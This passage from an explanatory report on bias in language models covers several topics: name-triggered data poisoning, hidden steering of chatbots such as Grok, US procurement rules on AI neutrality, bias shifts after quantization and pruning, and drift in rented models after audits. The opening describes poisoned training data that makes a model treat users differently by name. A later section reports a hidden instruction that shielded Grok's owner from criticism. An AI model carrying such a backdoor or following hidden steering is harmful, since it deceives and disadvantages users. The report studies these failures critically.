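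This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters. But Souly and colleagues always mixed their poisoned documents with plenty of similar text that lacked the trigger. Their models had this contrast from the start, which is probably why more clean text added little.

The result is relevant to bias in the ordinary sense because the trigger is a user's name. Names often indicate sex or ethnicity, and a model has no good reason to treat Michael differently from Alice. A test that left out the name would miss the bias. Training a model on the poisoned set alone would not show a developer that the set was safe either, because the set had almost no effect on its own. Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small models and data built for the purpose, so it is unknown how often this happens by accident.

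### When steering is legitimate

"All models are 'aligned' to some set of ideals or preferences," the computing professor Jeremy Blackburn told Czopek. A developer has to decide how a model will respond to an insult or a question about abortion, even if the decision is to leave it to the training data. On this view, no setting is neutral, and a person who calls a model biased may simply prefer other values.

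That is persuasive for questions of value, but many of the failures here didn't involve values. The race of the Founding Fathers is a historical fact, and whether a website checks passwords doesn't depend on anyone's politics. Phan and colleagues' training for even framing showed that a model can be more or less even-handed on contested questions too.

When a chatbot is steered on questions of values, it matters a great deal whether users know about the steering and can go elsewhere. A political party's chatbot can reasonably argue for the party's programme, because its visitors expect that. A hidden instruction to do the same in a general assistant would mislead people. Grok's February instruction was hidden, and it also protected the company's owner from criticism that users had asked about directly. Google's aim was easier to defend, but Google mistakenly applied it everywhere.

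China's content rules are public, so users can at least expect refusals. Making them public doesn't make the refusals legitimate, since people subject to the rules may have no real alternative, and the refused topics include the treatment of persecuted groups. The insecure code is worse in one respect, because a customer may not discover the flaws until someone breaks in, whereas a customer who sees a refusal can ask another model.

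An operator who changes a model's behavior for a legitimate reason still has to check for other effects. Tests limited to South African politics would have missed Grok's answers about baseball, and tests limited to political questions would have missed DeepSeek-R1's insecure code.

### Political neutrality in federal contracts

The US government has tried to write neutrality into its purchasing rules. President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" on 23 July 2025, about two weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. Under its "truth-seeking" principle, models must put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. Under its "ideological neutrality" principle, they must be nonpartisan, and developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor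 that breaks these terms and doesn't correct the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

The order names only one ideology as an example, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). It defines DEI to include false pictures like Gemini's and discrimination by race or sex, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The two principles can therefore conflict, because a truthful answer about the hidden dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues measured would have to describe something close to unconscious bias. Keeping ideology out of AI requires defining it, and the order's definition is a political choice.

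The exception for judgments that users can see could be wide. The order lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. xAI already publishes Grok's prompts, so Grok might satisfy this part of the order even though measurements show that it has moved to the right. Such disclosure would not have revealed that Grok 4 tended to look up Musk's opinions.

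The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, in December 2025. It requires agencies to obtain a vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, user guides, and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as paired questions on political topics. An agency that asks only for the minimum may see neither. OMB doesn't set a score that a model must reach. It recognises that the use matters and gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which neutrality is less relevant than truthfulness. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

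Vendors objected when the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed contract terms based on these principles. A contractors' association wrote that companies that merely pass on someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Others found "unbiased AI principles" too vague. Vendors have an interest in lighter obligations, but both points have some merit, because a reseller can't retrain a model and researchers' tests of political lean often give conflicting results.

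The GSA gave way on much of this. Its autumn 2026 terms, described in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), mostly drop the phrase and no longer forbid "partisan or ideological judgments". Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and must report changes that materially increase bias. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using it at any time. Will reported in *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) that some earlier critics were relieved but worried about how the terms would work in practice.

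The Pentagon has kept closer to the original. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that on 20 October 2026 it sent its purchasing officials template contract language for enforcing the "Unbiased AI Principles" and told them that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory. Officials can adapt the language to the risks of each purchase. A company that sells the same model through the GSA and to the Pentagon could have to meet two standards of neutrality.

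## Compressed language models

Compression can change a language model's answers even when the only aim is to save memory. A model with seven billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight. That is too much for most phones and many laptops, so developers also offer compressed copies, but they usually run their bias tests on the original.

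### Rounding and deleting weights

*Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software spaces 16 points evenly across the range of a block of weights and rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the block runs from −0.8 to 0.7, the points lie 0.1 apart and a weight of 0.537 becomes 0.5. With 8 bits, the same range has 256 points and the weight becomes 0.535. Rounding can shift a weight by up to 0.05 at 4 bits, but only about 0.003 at 8 bits. Some methods do more than round; GPTQ, for example, chooses values that keep each layer's output on sample text close to the original.

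*Pruning* deletes the weights, or sometimes whole layers, that seem to contribute least to a model's output. Deleting a single weight usually means setting it to zero, which saves no memory unless the software can skip zeros.

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) gave an early warning about both methods, based on image models. It found that compression hardly changed overall accuracy but caused a disproportionate number of errors on a small set of examples. Pruning particularly harmed performance on features underrepresented in the data.

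### Why some answers flip

When a language model chooses between two answers, it scores each one and picks the answer with the higher score. Suppose answer A scores 5.1 and answer B scores 5.0. If the rounding errors together raise B's score by 0.2 relative to A's, the model switches to B. If A had led by 3, the same error would not have changed the choice.

Errors like this can change many answers without changing the average. Suppose the error in the gap follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. A gap of 0.1 then reverses 31% of the time. If a model has gaps of this size on 1,000 questions and starts with 500 biased and 500 unbiased answers, about 154 answers will flip in each direction, so almost a third of the answers change but about 500 are still biased.

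The change in the biased share depends on how many answers were biased to begin with. If the model begins with 900 unbiased answers and 100 biased ones, about 278 of the unbiased answers become biased and 31 of the biased ones become unbiased, so the biased share rises from 10% to 35%. The errors are just as random as before, but more of them affect unbiased answers because there are more of those.

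### Fifty quantized models

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared models' answers before and after quantization. They tested ten models from the Llama, Ministral and Qwen families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion weights, and five quantized versions of each, four at 4 bits and one at 8 bits. All 60 models answered the same set of about 85,000 questions from 13 bias datasets.

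In nine datasets, the models chose from fixed options, and the researchers counted the option with the highest probability as the answer. One of these datasets, BBQ, describes two people, such as a man and a woman at a hospital, and asks which one is the nurse without giving enough information to tell. The right answer is "unknown". In the other four datasets, the models wrote freely and a safety classifier judged whether the text was harmful. The researchers switched off the random sampling that chatbots normally use, so they could attribute changed answers to quantization.

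Compression significantly changed 11.4% of average bias scores after a correction for the number of tests, about equally often for better and for worse. As with the pooled results in hiring, the averages hid other changes. Even where they stayed about the same, 13% to 14% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased on BBQ and a word-association test, and 21% did on a set of multi-turn chats. In another dataset, a Qwen model playing a Malaysian was asked to justify giving older adults little say in policy. The original model disagreed and praised their experience, while a 4-bit version listed reasons to limit their influence.

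The 21% figure is less reliable than the others because it depends on the classifier. When a graduate student checked a sample from three other free-text datasets, only 64% of the changes the classifier reported were real. The multiple-choice figures don't have this problem.

Uncertain answers flipped far more often than confident ones, as expected. Hua and colleagues scored uncertainty from 0, when one option has all the probability, to 1, when every option is equally likely. On most datasets, 10% to 20% of answers scoring above 0.66 flipped, compared with less than 2% of those scoring below 0.33. On a dataset about social stigmas, where uncertainty was near 0 for every answer, fewer than 1% flipped.

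Hua and colleagues tested whether uncertainty causes flipping by retraining the smallest Qwen 2.5 model on BBQ questions in two ways. One version learned to prefer "unknown" to the stereotyped answer, which made it more certain. The other learned to treat the two answers as equally likely. When the team rounded both versions to 4 bits, answers flipped more often where the training had raised uncertainty. This is good evidence that uncertainty causes flipping, but it comes from one small model, and the team acknowledges that retraining may have changed more than the model's uncertainty.

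Bias scores also changed more often when models were compressed to fewer bits. At 8 bits, about 2% of the average bias scores changed significantly, compared with 9% to 13% for the four 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Three models with seven or eight billion weights had significant-change rates of 2%, 7% and 9%, and the 14-billion-weight model was no more stable than much smaller ones.

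Hua and colleagues also report that bias worsened by up to 18.6 percentage points for some groups and improved by 14.1 for others. These figures come from different models, although they describe them as a range within one model. The first is for questions about men in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, whose answers about women worsened by nearly as much, 17.0 points. The second is for only 64 questions about short people in the largest Qwen 2.5 model. Averaged over the largest model's quantized versions, biased answers fell by 10.3 points for short people and rose by 7 points for men, which is a better example of bias changing in opposite directions within one model. Across all 50 quantized models, the changes were smaller, with a fall of 1.1 points for short people and a rise of 1.6 points for men.

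### New prejudice or more guessing?

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, describe a shift toward stereotypes rather than flips in both directions. They gave three models with roughly four to seven billion weights 12,148 BBQ questions whose right answer was "unknown", and asked each question five times. Of the questions on which the original model had never chosen the stereotype, the 4-bit versions chose it at least once on 2.2% to 5.6%, and the 3-bit versions on 6% to 21%.

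This selection guarantees that every change is for the worse, because a question with no stereotyped answers can't improve. The averages over all questions are more informative:

| Answer | Original models | 3-bit versions |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 76.4% | 63.1% |
| The person who fits the stereotype | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The other person | 6.1% | 12.7% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other two from 100%. The share of "unknown" answers fell by 13.3 points, and the two kinds of wrong answer rose almost equally, by 6.7 and 6.6 points. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that quantization makes models fall back on stereotypes learned in pre-training. On average, though, the result looks more like models guessing where they previously answered "unknown". That is a different fault from a new prejudice, but it is still a fault, and the 3-bit models gave more stereotyped answers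 than the originals.

How the models answered before compression helps explain why the two studies found different patterns. Hua and colleagues note that, with their way of reading answers, the models gave "unknown" almost no probability on BBQ. The typical uncertainty score was about 0.63, the value for an exact tie between two of three options (log 2 / log 3). Their models were nearly tied between the two people, so answers could flip either way. Rath and Maliakkal's models usually answered "unknown" before compression, so compression could turn more good answers into bad ones.

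Rath and Maliakkal's study of pruning, *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), includes stronger evidence of a lean toward stereotypes. They used the Wanda method, which keeps the weights that matter most on ordinary text. When it removed half of the weights in the main layers of Mistral-7B, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 28.2% to 51.9%, an increase of 84%. A model that never answered "unknown" and picked a person at random would reach only 50%. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by just 3.5%, so the pruned model could easily have passed a routine quality check. But the same pruning barely changed the stereotyped share in Google's Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini.

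After pruning with Wanda removed 70% of the weights, stereotyped answers appeared on 47% to 59% of the questions that had none before. Gemma's answers were probably random, since it answered "unknown" 33.7% of the time and chose the stereotype 33.2% of the time, leaving 33.1% for the other person. Five random picks from these three options would include the stereotype at least once 87% of the time.

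Rath and Maliakkal compare this 47% to 59% with Hua and colleagues' 21% and call pruning the greater risk, but the comparison doesn't work because the two figures count different things. A better one uses the two models that appear in both of Rath and Maliakkal's studies. For Mistral, new stereotyped answers appeared on 41% of the questions after pruning removed half of the weights and on 18% after quantization to 3 bits. For Phi, the figures were 8% and 21%, so quantization did worse. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites two other direct comparisons that found pruning riskier than quantization. In Rath and Maliakkal's tests, deleting single weights saved no storage or time, so there is little reason to accept the risk on ordinary hardware.

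### Why the studies disagree

The choice of measure can reverse a result even for the same model. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested seven kinds of quantization on four models with 8 or 14 billion weights. Quantization seemed to reduce bias slightly when the test compared the probabilities of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences, but stereotyping and unfair decisions tended to increase in the models' written answers. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that the quantized models gave both kinds of sentence lower probabilities, so the smaller gap reflected general uncertainty rather than less bias. Toxic language became less common, but the strongest compression also made the answers less useful.

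The studies disagree most clearly about how compression affects different groups. Wu, Semenova and colleagues applied 11 compression methods to three models with eight or nine billion weights in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026). They used WinoBias, which tests which worker a model links to a pronoun. One 3-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B preferred the stereotyped answer about 6 points more often for men and 4 points less often for women, so the overall score hardly changed. Marcuzzi and colleagues used the same test and the same Llama model, among others, but found that the difference in accuracy between men and women generally changed by less than 3 points.

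Neither the model nor the benchmark can explain that contrast. Wu and colleagues compared the scores of a stereotyped answer and a reference answer, while Marcuzzi and colleagues checked whether the written answer was correct. A score can change a lot without changing whether the model's written answer is correct. The compression methods also differed. The other large, opposite shifts that Wu and colleagues highlight came from deleting 15% of a model's layers, a form of pruning, which Marcuzzi and colleagues did not test.

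Some of the most striking group results are very imprecise. In one pruned Qwen model, bias against people with Down's syndrome appeared to rise by 37.5 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 74. Anyone who searches many groups, models and methods will find a few extreme values by chance.

Compression affects some models more than others. At 3 bits, Mistral-7B gave stereotyped answers to 17.7% of the questions it had previously answered without stereotypes, compared with 6.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, a model of about the same size. The measured effect also depends on the wording of the prompt. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) tested ten small models and their quantized versions on BBQ questions, using five prompt wordings. In 36 of 50 comparisons, quantization appeared to raise the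 rate of biased answers under some wordings and lower it under others, so a study with one wording could have reported either result.

Random flipping also affects answers unrelated to bias. Wu and colleagues found that even mild compression changed 22% to 35% of correct answers to factual questions into wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell much less, so other answers must have gone from wrong to right. This supports the view that many bias flips are noise. But noise can still be unfair if a model is less certain about some groups, because the same rounding errors will then change more of its answers about them.

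### What multiple-choice tests miss

People seldom ask a chatbot to choose between a stereotype and "unknown". *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested two newer and larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, by having them continue articles that opened with a stereotype. According to an AI judge, at full precision Qwen challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype in 85.6% of its answers and Gemma in 63.4%.

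With quantization down to 4 bits per weight, these shares changed by less than 5 points. Ferrara also checked for noise directly, using a different set of loaded requests. Moderate quantization changed whether Qwen endorsed a stereotype on 9% to 13% of the prompts, about what one would expect from sampling new answers from the original model, so such flips are not evidence that quantization changed anything. Sampling can't explain the flips Hua and colleagues found, because they had switched it off, but many of their models' choices were so nearly tied that a tiny disturbance could reverse them.

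At 2.8 bits and below, the share of answers that resisted the stereotype fell by 25 to 54 points. Two compressed versions of Qwen often repeated the opening they were given. A 1-bit model that another company trained from Qwen continued the text instead, and endorsed the stereotype in 28.1% of its answers, up from 7.7%. Ordinary safety checks barely detected these changes. The 1-bit model still refused nearly all harmful requests, and its accuracy on BBQ fell by only 7.7 points. Gemma at 2.2 bits answered every BBQ question correctly, although it resisted stereotypes 28 points less often than the original. A second AI judge put Gemma's drop at about 10 points, so only the 1-bit result is reliable.

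Ferrara's models are the largest in any of these studies, and their 4-bit versions were more stable than much of the earlier work suggests. Their size, their newer training or the different test could explain this. The study tested no version between 2.8 and 4.0 bits, so the point at which the models start to fail is unknown. None of the studies examined real decisions, such as which applicants a compressed model would recommend. A deployer can learn from the results what might go wrong, but not how often it will in a particular job.

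### What to test again after compression

A deployer should test the exact file it plans to use, on the software that will run it. Labels are a poor guide to how much a file has been compressed. Ferrara found that files labeled "3-bit" stored 4.0 to 4.3 bits per weight. Both the original and the compressed model should answer the same questions from the actual task, each asked in several wordings. If the system uses random sampling, the original should answer twice to show how many answers change without compression.

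The direction of the flips then helps to separate noise from a lean. If *b* answers become biased and *c* become unbiased, a standard test for paired answers is:

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

Suppose 130 of 1,000 answers flip. If 70 flip toward bias and 60 away from it, *z* is 0.9, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If 90 flip toward bias and 40 away, *z* is 4.4, and the compressed model has almost certainly become more biased on these questions. The deployer should repeat the calculation for each group, using far more than 64 questions per group, and compare how often each group's answers flip in either direction. If the model's scores feed a threshold, the deployer should also recheck the selection rates and error rates on each side of it.

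Refusals and "unknown" answers should be counted separately. In Paxton and colleagues' study, 26 of the 50 quantized versions gave fewer biased answers, but 20 of those 26 also answered "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer. In one question, a Hispanic truck driver pays with an exclusive credit card and an African truck driver pays with a food-assistance card. When asked who has the exclusive card, the original model named the African driver. The compressed model replied that it couldn't be determined, which is no longer biased but is still wrong.

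If there is enough memory, 8 bits are usually safer than 4, but an 8-bit model still needs testing. The largest drop in biased answers that Paxton and colleagues measured, 15 points, came from an 8-bit method that also rounds the model's intermediate results. Overall accuracy fell by less than half a point, while wrong "unknown" answers rose by 16 points.

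## Language models updated or replaced after an audit

A company that compresses a model itself knows when the model changed, but most companies rent a language model from a provider. Their software sends each request to the provider's servers with a model name, and the provider decides which model runs under that name. The provider can therefore change the model as soon as the day after a bias audit measures its answers.

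*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change that can follow an audit of a language model. In *version drift*, the name still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it serves that model, for instance with new safety filters, default settings or infrastructure. Switching to a quantized copy would be another example. In *product drift*, the provider replaces the model behind the name, redirects requests to a newer one, or shuts the model down.

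People have suspected version drift almost since ChatGPT appeared. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions quite differently in June than they had in March. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) saw no evidence that the models had become less capable. The models responded differently to certain prompts, and slightly different prompts restored their performance. The change still matters for a bias audit, because the auditor measures how a model responds to a fixed prompt.

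### One pitch and 36 names

Facchini built a simple investment tool and audited the models behind it three times in 13 months. Facchini prompted each model to act as an experienced venture capitalist and gave it a description of a start-up with a language-learning tool, along with the founder's name and university. The model had to output a decision on whether to invest and, if so, the amount in euros.

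The 36 names, such as Molly Smith, Jean Martin and Yinuo Wang, suggested a man or a woman from one of six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma. The university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Pairing every name with every university gave 216 founders. Facchini submitted the pitch to each model 25 times for each founder, which made 5,400 requests per model per pitch. The first round, in September 2025, covered four models, and the second, in September 2026, covered six. Five weeks later, Facchini tested six models on the same pitch and five new pitches, which brought the total to 248,400 requests.

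To compare models that invest different sums, Facchini uses a standard measure called Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average amount for elite founders − average amount for other founders) / standard deviation of the amounts

In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave elite founders €16,950 more than other founders, about 14% of its average investment. The standard deviation was about €36,000, so the effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.47. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

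The premium for elite universities ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 across the 16 runs with the original pitch. Across all six pitches, it was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions all came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Women also received more than men in all 16 runs with the original pitch, with *d* between 0.07 and 0.54.

Facchini does not claim that the elite premium is unfair, because an investor may learn something about a founder from their degree. The premium served as a test case because it was large and appeared in every model. The differences by sex and origin are harder to justify. They are also harder to measure, because Facchini had an earlier OpenAI model generate the names and never checked whether people would read them as intended.

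### The same name a year later

In September 2026, Facchini could still reach only one of the four original models, GPT-4.1, under the same name. It was a dated version, which providers offer to customers who want a model to stay fixed. The prompts were identical, character for character. The table gives *d* for each comparison.

| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
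| Elite over other universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women over men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French over White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma over White American | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Kurdish over White American | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Han Chinese over White American | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Latinx over White American | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Chinese over American universities | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
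| British over American universities | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The elite premium fell to about four fifths of its original size. Nearly all of the fall came from the American universities, where Harvard's advantage over Utah shrank from €29,269 to €17,629, while the British and Chinese gaps barely changed. In 2025, the model had favoured all five other groups over White Americans, but a year later only the preference for Roma founders was still clear.

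There is good evidence that the overall pattern changed, and weaker evidence about which parts of it did. The fall in the elite premium and the loss of the French one are both statistically significant if the 5,400 requests are treated as independent. But those requests contain only 36 names, six for each group, and a model may respond to a particular name for reasons unrelated to its group. When Facchini allowed for this, no single change was significant after a correction for multiple tests, though a joint test of all nine changes still was (*p* = 0.005).

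The cause is unknown. OpenAI says in its documentation that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but no evidence links such a change to these results. The model may also have been replaced without notice, since Facchini's software did not record which model answered in 2025.

### Telling a real change from noise

The October run shows how much GPT-4.1's results vary over five weeks. The elite premium had changed ten times as much over the year as in those five weeks, and the French premium four times as much. The premium for women changed by the same amount in both periods, so its rise and fall could easily be noise.

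GPT-5.6 Sol was much less steady. Its elite premium was 0.34 in September, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.40, and 0.17 in October. Facchini attributes the difference to instability, because the premium had also moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run. An auditor with only the overall September and October figures would report a large drop. The confidence interval accounts for random variation between single requests, but not for variation between batches of requests.

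Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is the hardest case to interpret. Its premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in the five weeks, the gap in euros nearly doubled, and the change passed the stricter test based on names. The share of its answers that were exactly €420,000 rose from 5% to 28%. Facchini used the same code and settings both times, and the answers came back with the same model name. But the provider's servers processed the last four fifths of the October requests far faster than the first fifth, so they may have handled the two groups differently. With only one repeat, Facchini can't say whether the rise lasted.

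The premium also varied with the start-up being pitched. In each of the five models other than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest premium was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the smallest. GPT-4.1's change over a year was smaller than this variation. The pitches always ran in the same order, so some of the variation may come from the time of day.

An auditor therefore needs to use several versions of the task and repeat each run to measure the noise, as with a compressed model. Sending the requests in random order would also separate the effect of the pitch from the effect of the time of day.

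### Successors with a different bias

The other three original models had been withdrawn by the second round. The hosting service Together AI removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from its pay-per-request platform on 14 May 2026, Mistral retired its model on 31 May, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

A customer would normally move to the provider's next model. Facchini compared the elite premium in each original with that in its successor:

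| Provider | *d*, original | *d*, successor | Gap in euros, original | Gap in euros, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.37 | 0.34 | 12,966 | 24,987 |
| Google | 0.42 | 0.41 | 32,141 | 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.77 | 31,421 | 75,055 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.51 | 24,084 | 19,691 |

The two measures give different results in three of the four rows. At Mistral, *d* more than doubled while the gap in euros fell, because the new model's amounts varied much less and *d* divides the gap by that variation. At OpenAI, *d* fell slightly while the gap in euros almost doubled. A founder would care about the gap in euros, but *d* is more useful for comparing models that invest on different scales.

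DeepSeek's premium for elite founders grew on both measures, and it shifted mainly from how much founders received to whether they were funded. The old model funded elite founders slightly more often than others, and gave those it funded €30,435 more. The new one funded about nine in ten elite founders and fewer than six in ten of the rest, but the difference in amounts among funded founders shrank to €9,403. An audit of only those amounts would have shown a big improvement. DeepSeek's preference for women also grew, from 0.19 to 0.54.

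DeepSeek's two increases were the only individual changes that remained statistically significant after the strictest correction for the number of tests, although the overall pattern of effects differed in all four pairs. Only the OpenAI models ran on the same day. The other pairs ran a year apart, so the effect of replacing the model can't be separated from the effect of time passing.

Facchini theorizes from these results that a whole class of models, which learn from similar data, can share a bias, even though evidence of the bias applies only to one model on one date. The sixteen positive premiums fit the theory but are a weak test of it, because Facchini formulated it after seeing the first two rounds.

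### A reviewer that became stricter

An update can also change how strict a model is with everyone. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, before the conference had made its decisions. The models rated each paper from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave 62% a rating of 3 or 4, while Opus 5.5, released in September, gave 10% a rating that high. Ninety-five papers fell from a 3 or 4 to a lower rating, and none moved the other way. Between two Gemini models, the share rated 3 or 4 fell from 68% to 15% on 60 papers.

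Noise can't explain falls of this size. When Guo reran each version on a smaller set of 22 to 24 papers, between one and five papers switched between accept and reject. Clearer instructions didn't close the gap between versions either. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of that set and Opus 5.5 accepted 12% when told that about 30% of submissions are accepted and that ratings should reflect this. OpenAI's models were strict in every generation, so a large shift is not inevitable.

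The two Opus versions still agreed fairly well about which papers were better. Guo also asked each version where a paper would rank among all submissions. The two versions' rankings of 57 papers correlated at 0.73, although the shares they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. Rankings from two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 or 0.94, so the update changed the ranking somewhat.

To find where the strictness came from, Guo split reviewing into writing a critique and turning it into a rating. For 79 papers, Guo took both versions' reviews and removed every score and recommendation. Each version then rated both critiques without seeing the paper. The fall from 65% to 14% in the versions' own reviews of these papers breaks down as follows:

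- Replacing the older critique with the newer one lowered the share accepted by 35 points, averaged over the two versions as raters.
- Replacing the older rater with the newer one, for the same critique, *raised* the share by 14 points.
- The remaining 30 points come from how far each version's review was kinder than its own critique. Opus 4.6 accepted 65% of papers in its reviews but only 28% when it saw nothing but its critiques, a difference of 37 points. For Opus 5.5, the figures were 14% and 7%, a difference of 7.

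The sum is −35 + 14 − 30 = −51 points, which is the whole gap, so much of the change comes from what the newer version writes about a paper. A third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, also accepted the newer critiques 35 points less often, and the difference was still 24 points after Guo had them rewritten in neutral language. The rewritten newer critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 in the older ones. GPT-6.1 Sol found that the papers supported most of these weaknesses (83% and 87%), so the newer version seems to find more real faults rather than invent them.

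The exact breakdown depends on the set-up. In a test on 22 papers, the raters could see the paper as well as the critique. Opus 5.5 then became the harsher rater by 14 points, and the newer critiques still lowered the share by 36 points.

### Why a general shift can become a group bias

Guo found a change in leniency but did not compare groups of authors. The change matters for bias when a fixed threshold turns the scores into decisions. A rule that flags every paper rated below 3 would have flagged 4 of 22 papers under Opus 4.6 and 21 of 24 under Opus 5.5.

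The same shift in a hiring tool could change its impact ratio. Suppose applicants' scores in two groups follow bell curves of the same width, and group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower than group A's. A lenient version that passes 62% of group A would pass 50% of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.81, which just meets the four-fifths rule. If a stricter version lowers everyone's score by the same amount and passes 10% of group A, it passes only 5.7% of group B, and the ratio falls to 0.57. The tool would now fail an audit it had passed, even though the gap between the groups' average scores hasn't changed.

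A user could instead reset the threshold for each version. Guo tried this by selecting the top 30% of papers in each version's ranking. The two Opus versions then agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when Guo used their raw ratings. Two random selections of that size would also agree on about 32. But the method needs a batch of cases to rank, and it would pass 30% of even a very weak batch. It also did not clearly bring the decisions closer to human reviewers' ratings. Guo registered further tests against the conference's decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026.

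### Does bias shrink in newer models?

An outdated audit may overstate the bias of current models, because newer models may be less biased. Queen and Zou (2026) offer some support for this in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend line to each effect. They call a finding "expired" if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026. Of the findings, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had become stronger. One expired finding was that 55% of the references in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake.

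Most of the findings about social bias had weakened, meaning the biases were smaller but still present. Most of the expired findings were failures of ability, such as miscounting letters, which developers fix as models improve. A bias may not disappear with these improvements, since a very capable model can still prefer Harvard. Three findings grew stronger, including the tendency of models that grade text to favour their own writing. This matters if a model screens applications that people wrote with its help.

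Other evidence suggests that bias can grow in later models. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) had language models simulate the decisions of people from different social groups. GPT-4o and other leading models of the time showed larger differences between groups than earlier models did, although they showed little bias when asked directly. Some of these differences match the direction of real differences in behaviour, so part of the increase may come from better imitation. But the contrast between what the models said and what they decided resembles the gap between open and hidden prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found with dialect. More recently, DeepSeek's successor showed a much larger elite premium than the model it replaced.

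These results are compatible because Queen and Zou estimated a trend across many models, and they note that an effect can stay strong in a single model after the finding has expired. The findings they studied were also famous, so developers had reason to address them. The average trend is encouraging, but a company can't use it to predict whether its next update will make a particular decision fairer.

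### How much warning users get

Facchini also read the public policies and contracts of the five providers tested and of Together AI. No company promised in its contracts to keep a model the same or to announce changes to it. The notice periods appear only in documentation, which the companies can edit. OpenAI and Mistral state six months' notice for generally available models, but gave three months for GPT-4.1 and for the Mistral model in the study. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason for shortening it for GPT-4.1. Anthropic states 60 days, Together AI two to three weeks, and Google no minimum for its stable models.

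A provider can also keep accepting requests under a model's name after replacing the model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed this in its changelog, but not in the answers that customers received. The elite premium was 0.41 in the older model and 0.61 in the newer one.

Published research has the same problem. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) found that, across 1,845 comparisons of language models, the median model was 474 days old when the study appeared online. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of language models in biomedical papers, and 41.6% were of models with a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. Some models disappear much sooner. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes an experiment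 from May and June 2026 that used 15 models, ten of which were no longer available by 17 August. Nobody can repeat such an experiment to check whether a surprising result was an error.

### Rules that assume a stable system

New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and an audit can serve as evidence for up to a year. A rented model can change or become unavailable in that time. In Facchini's first round, three of the four models became unavailable within nine months, and the fourth gave a different pattern of results at the end of the year. Facchini found no notice period as long as twelve months.

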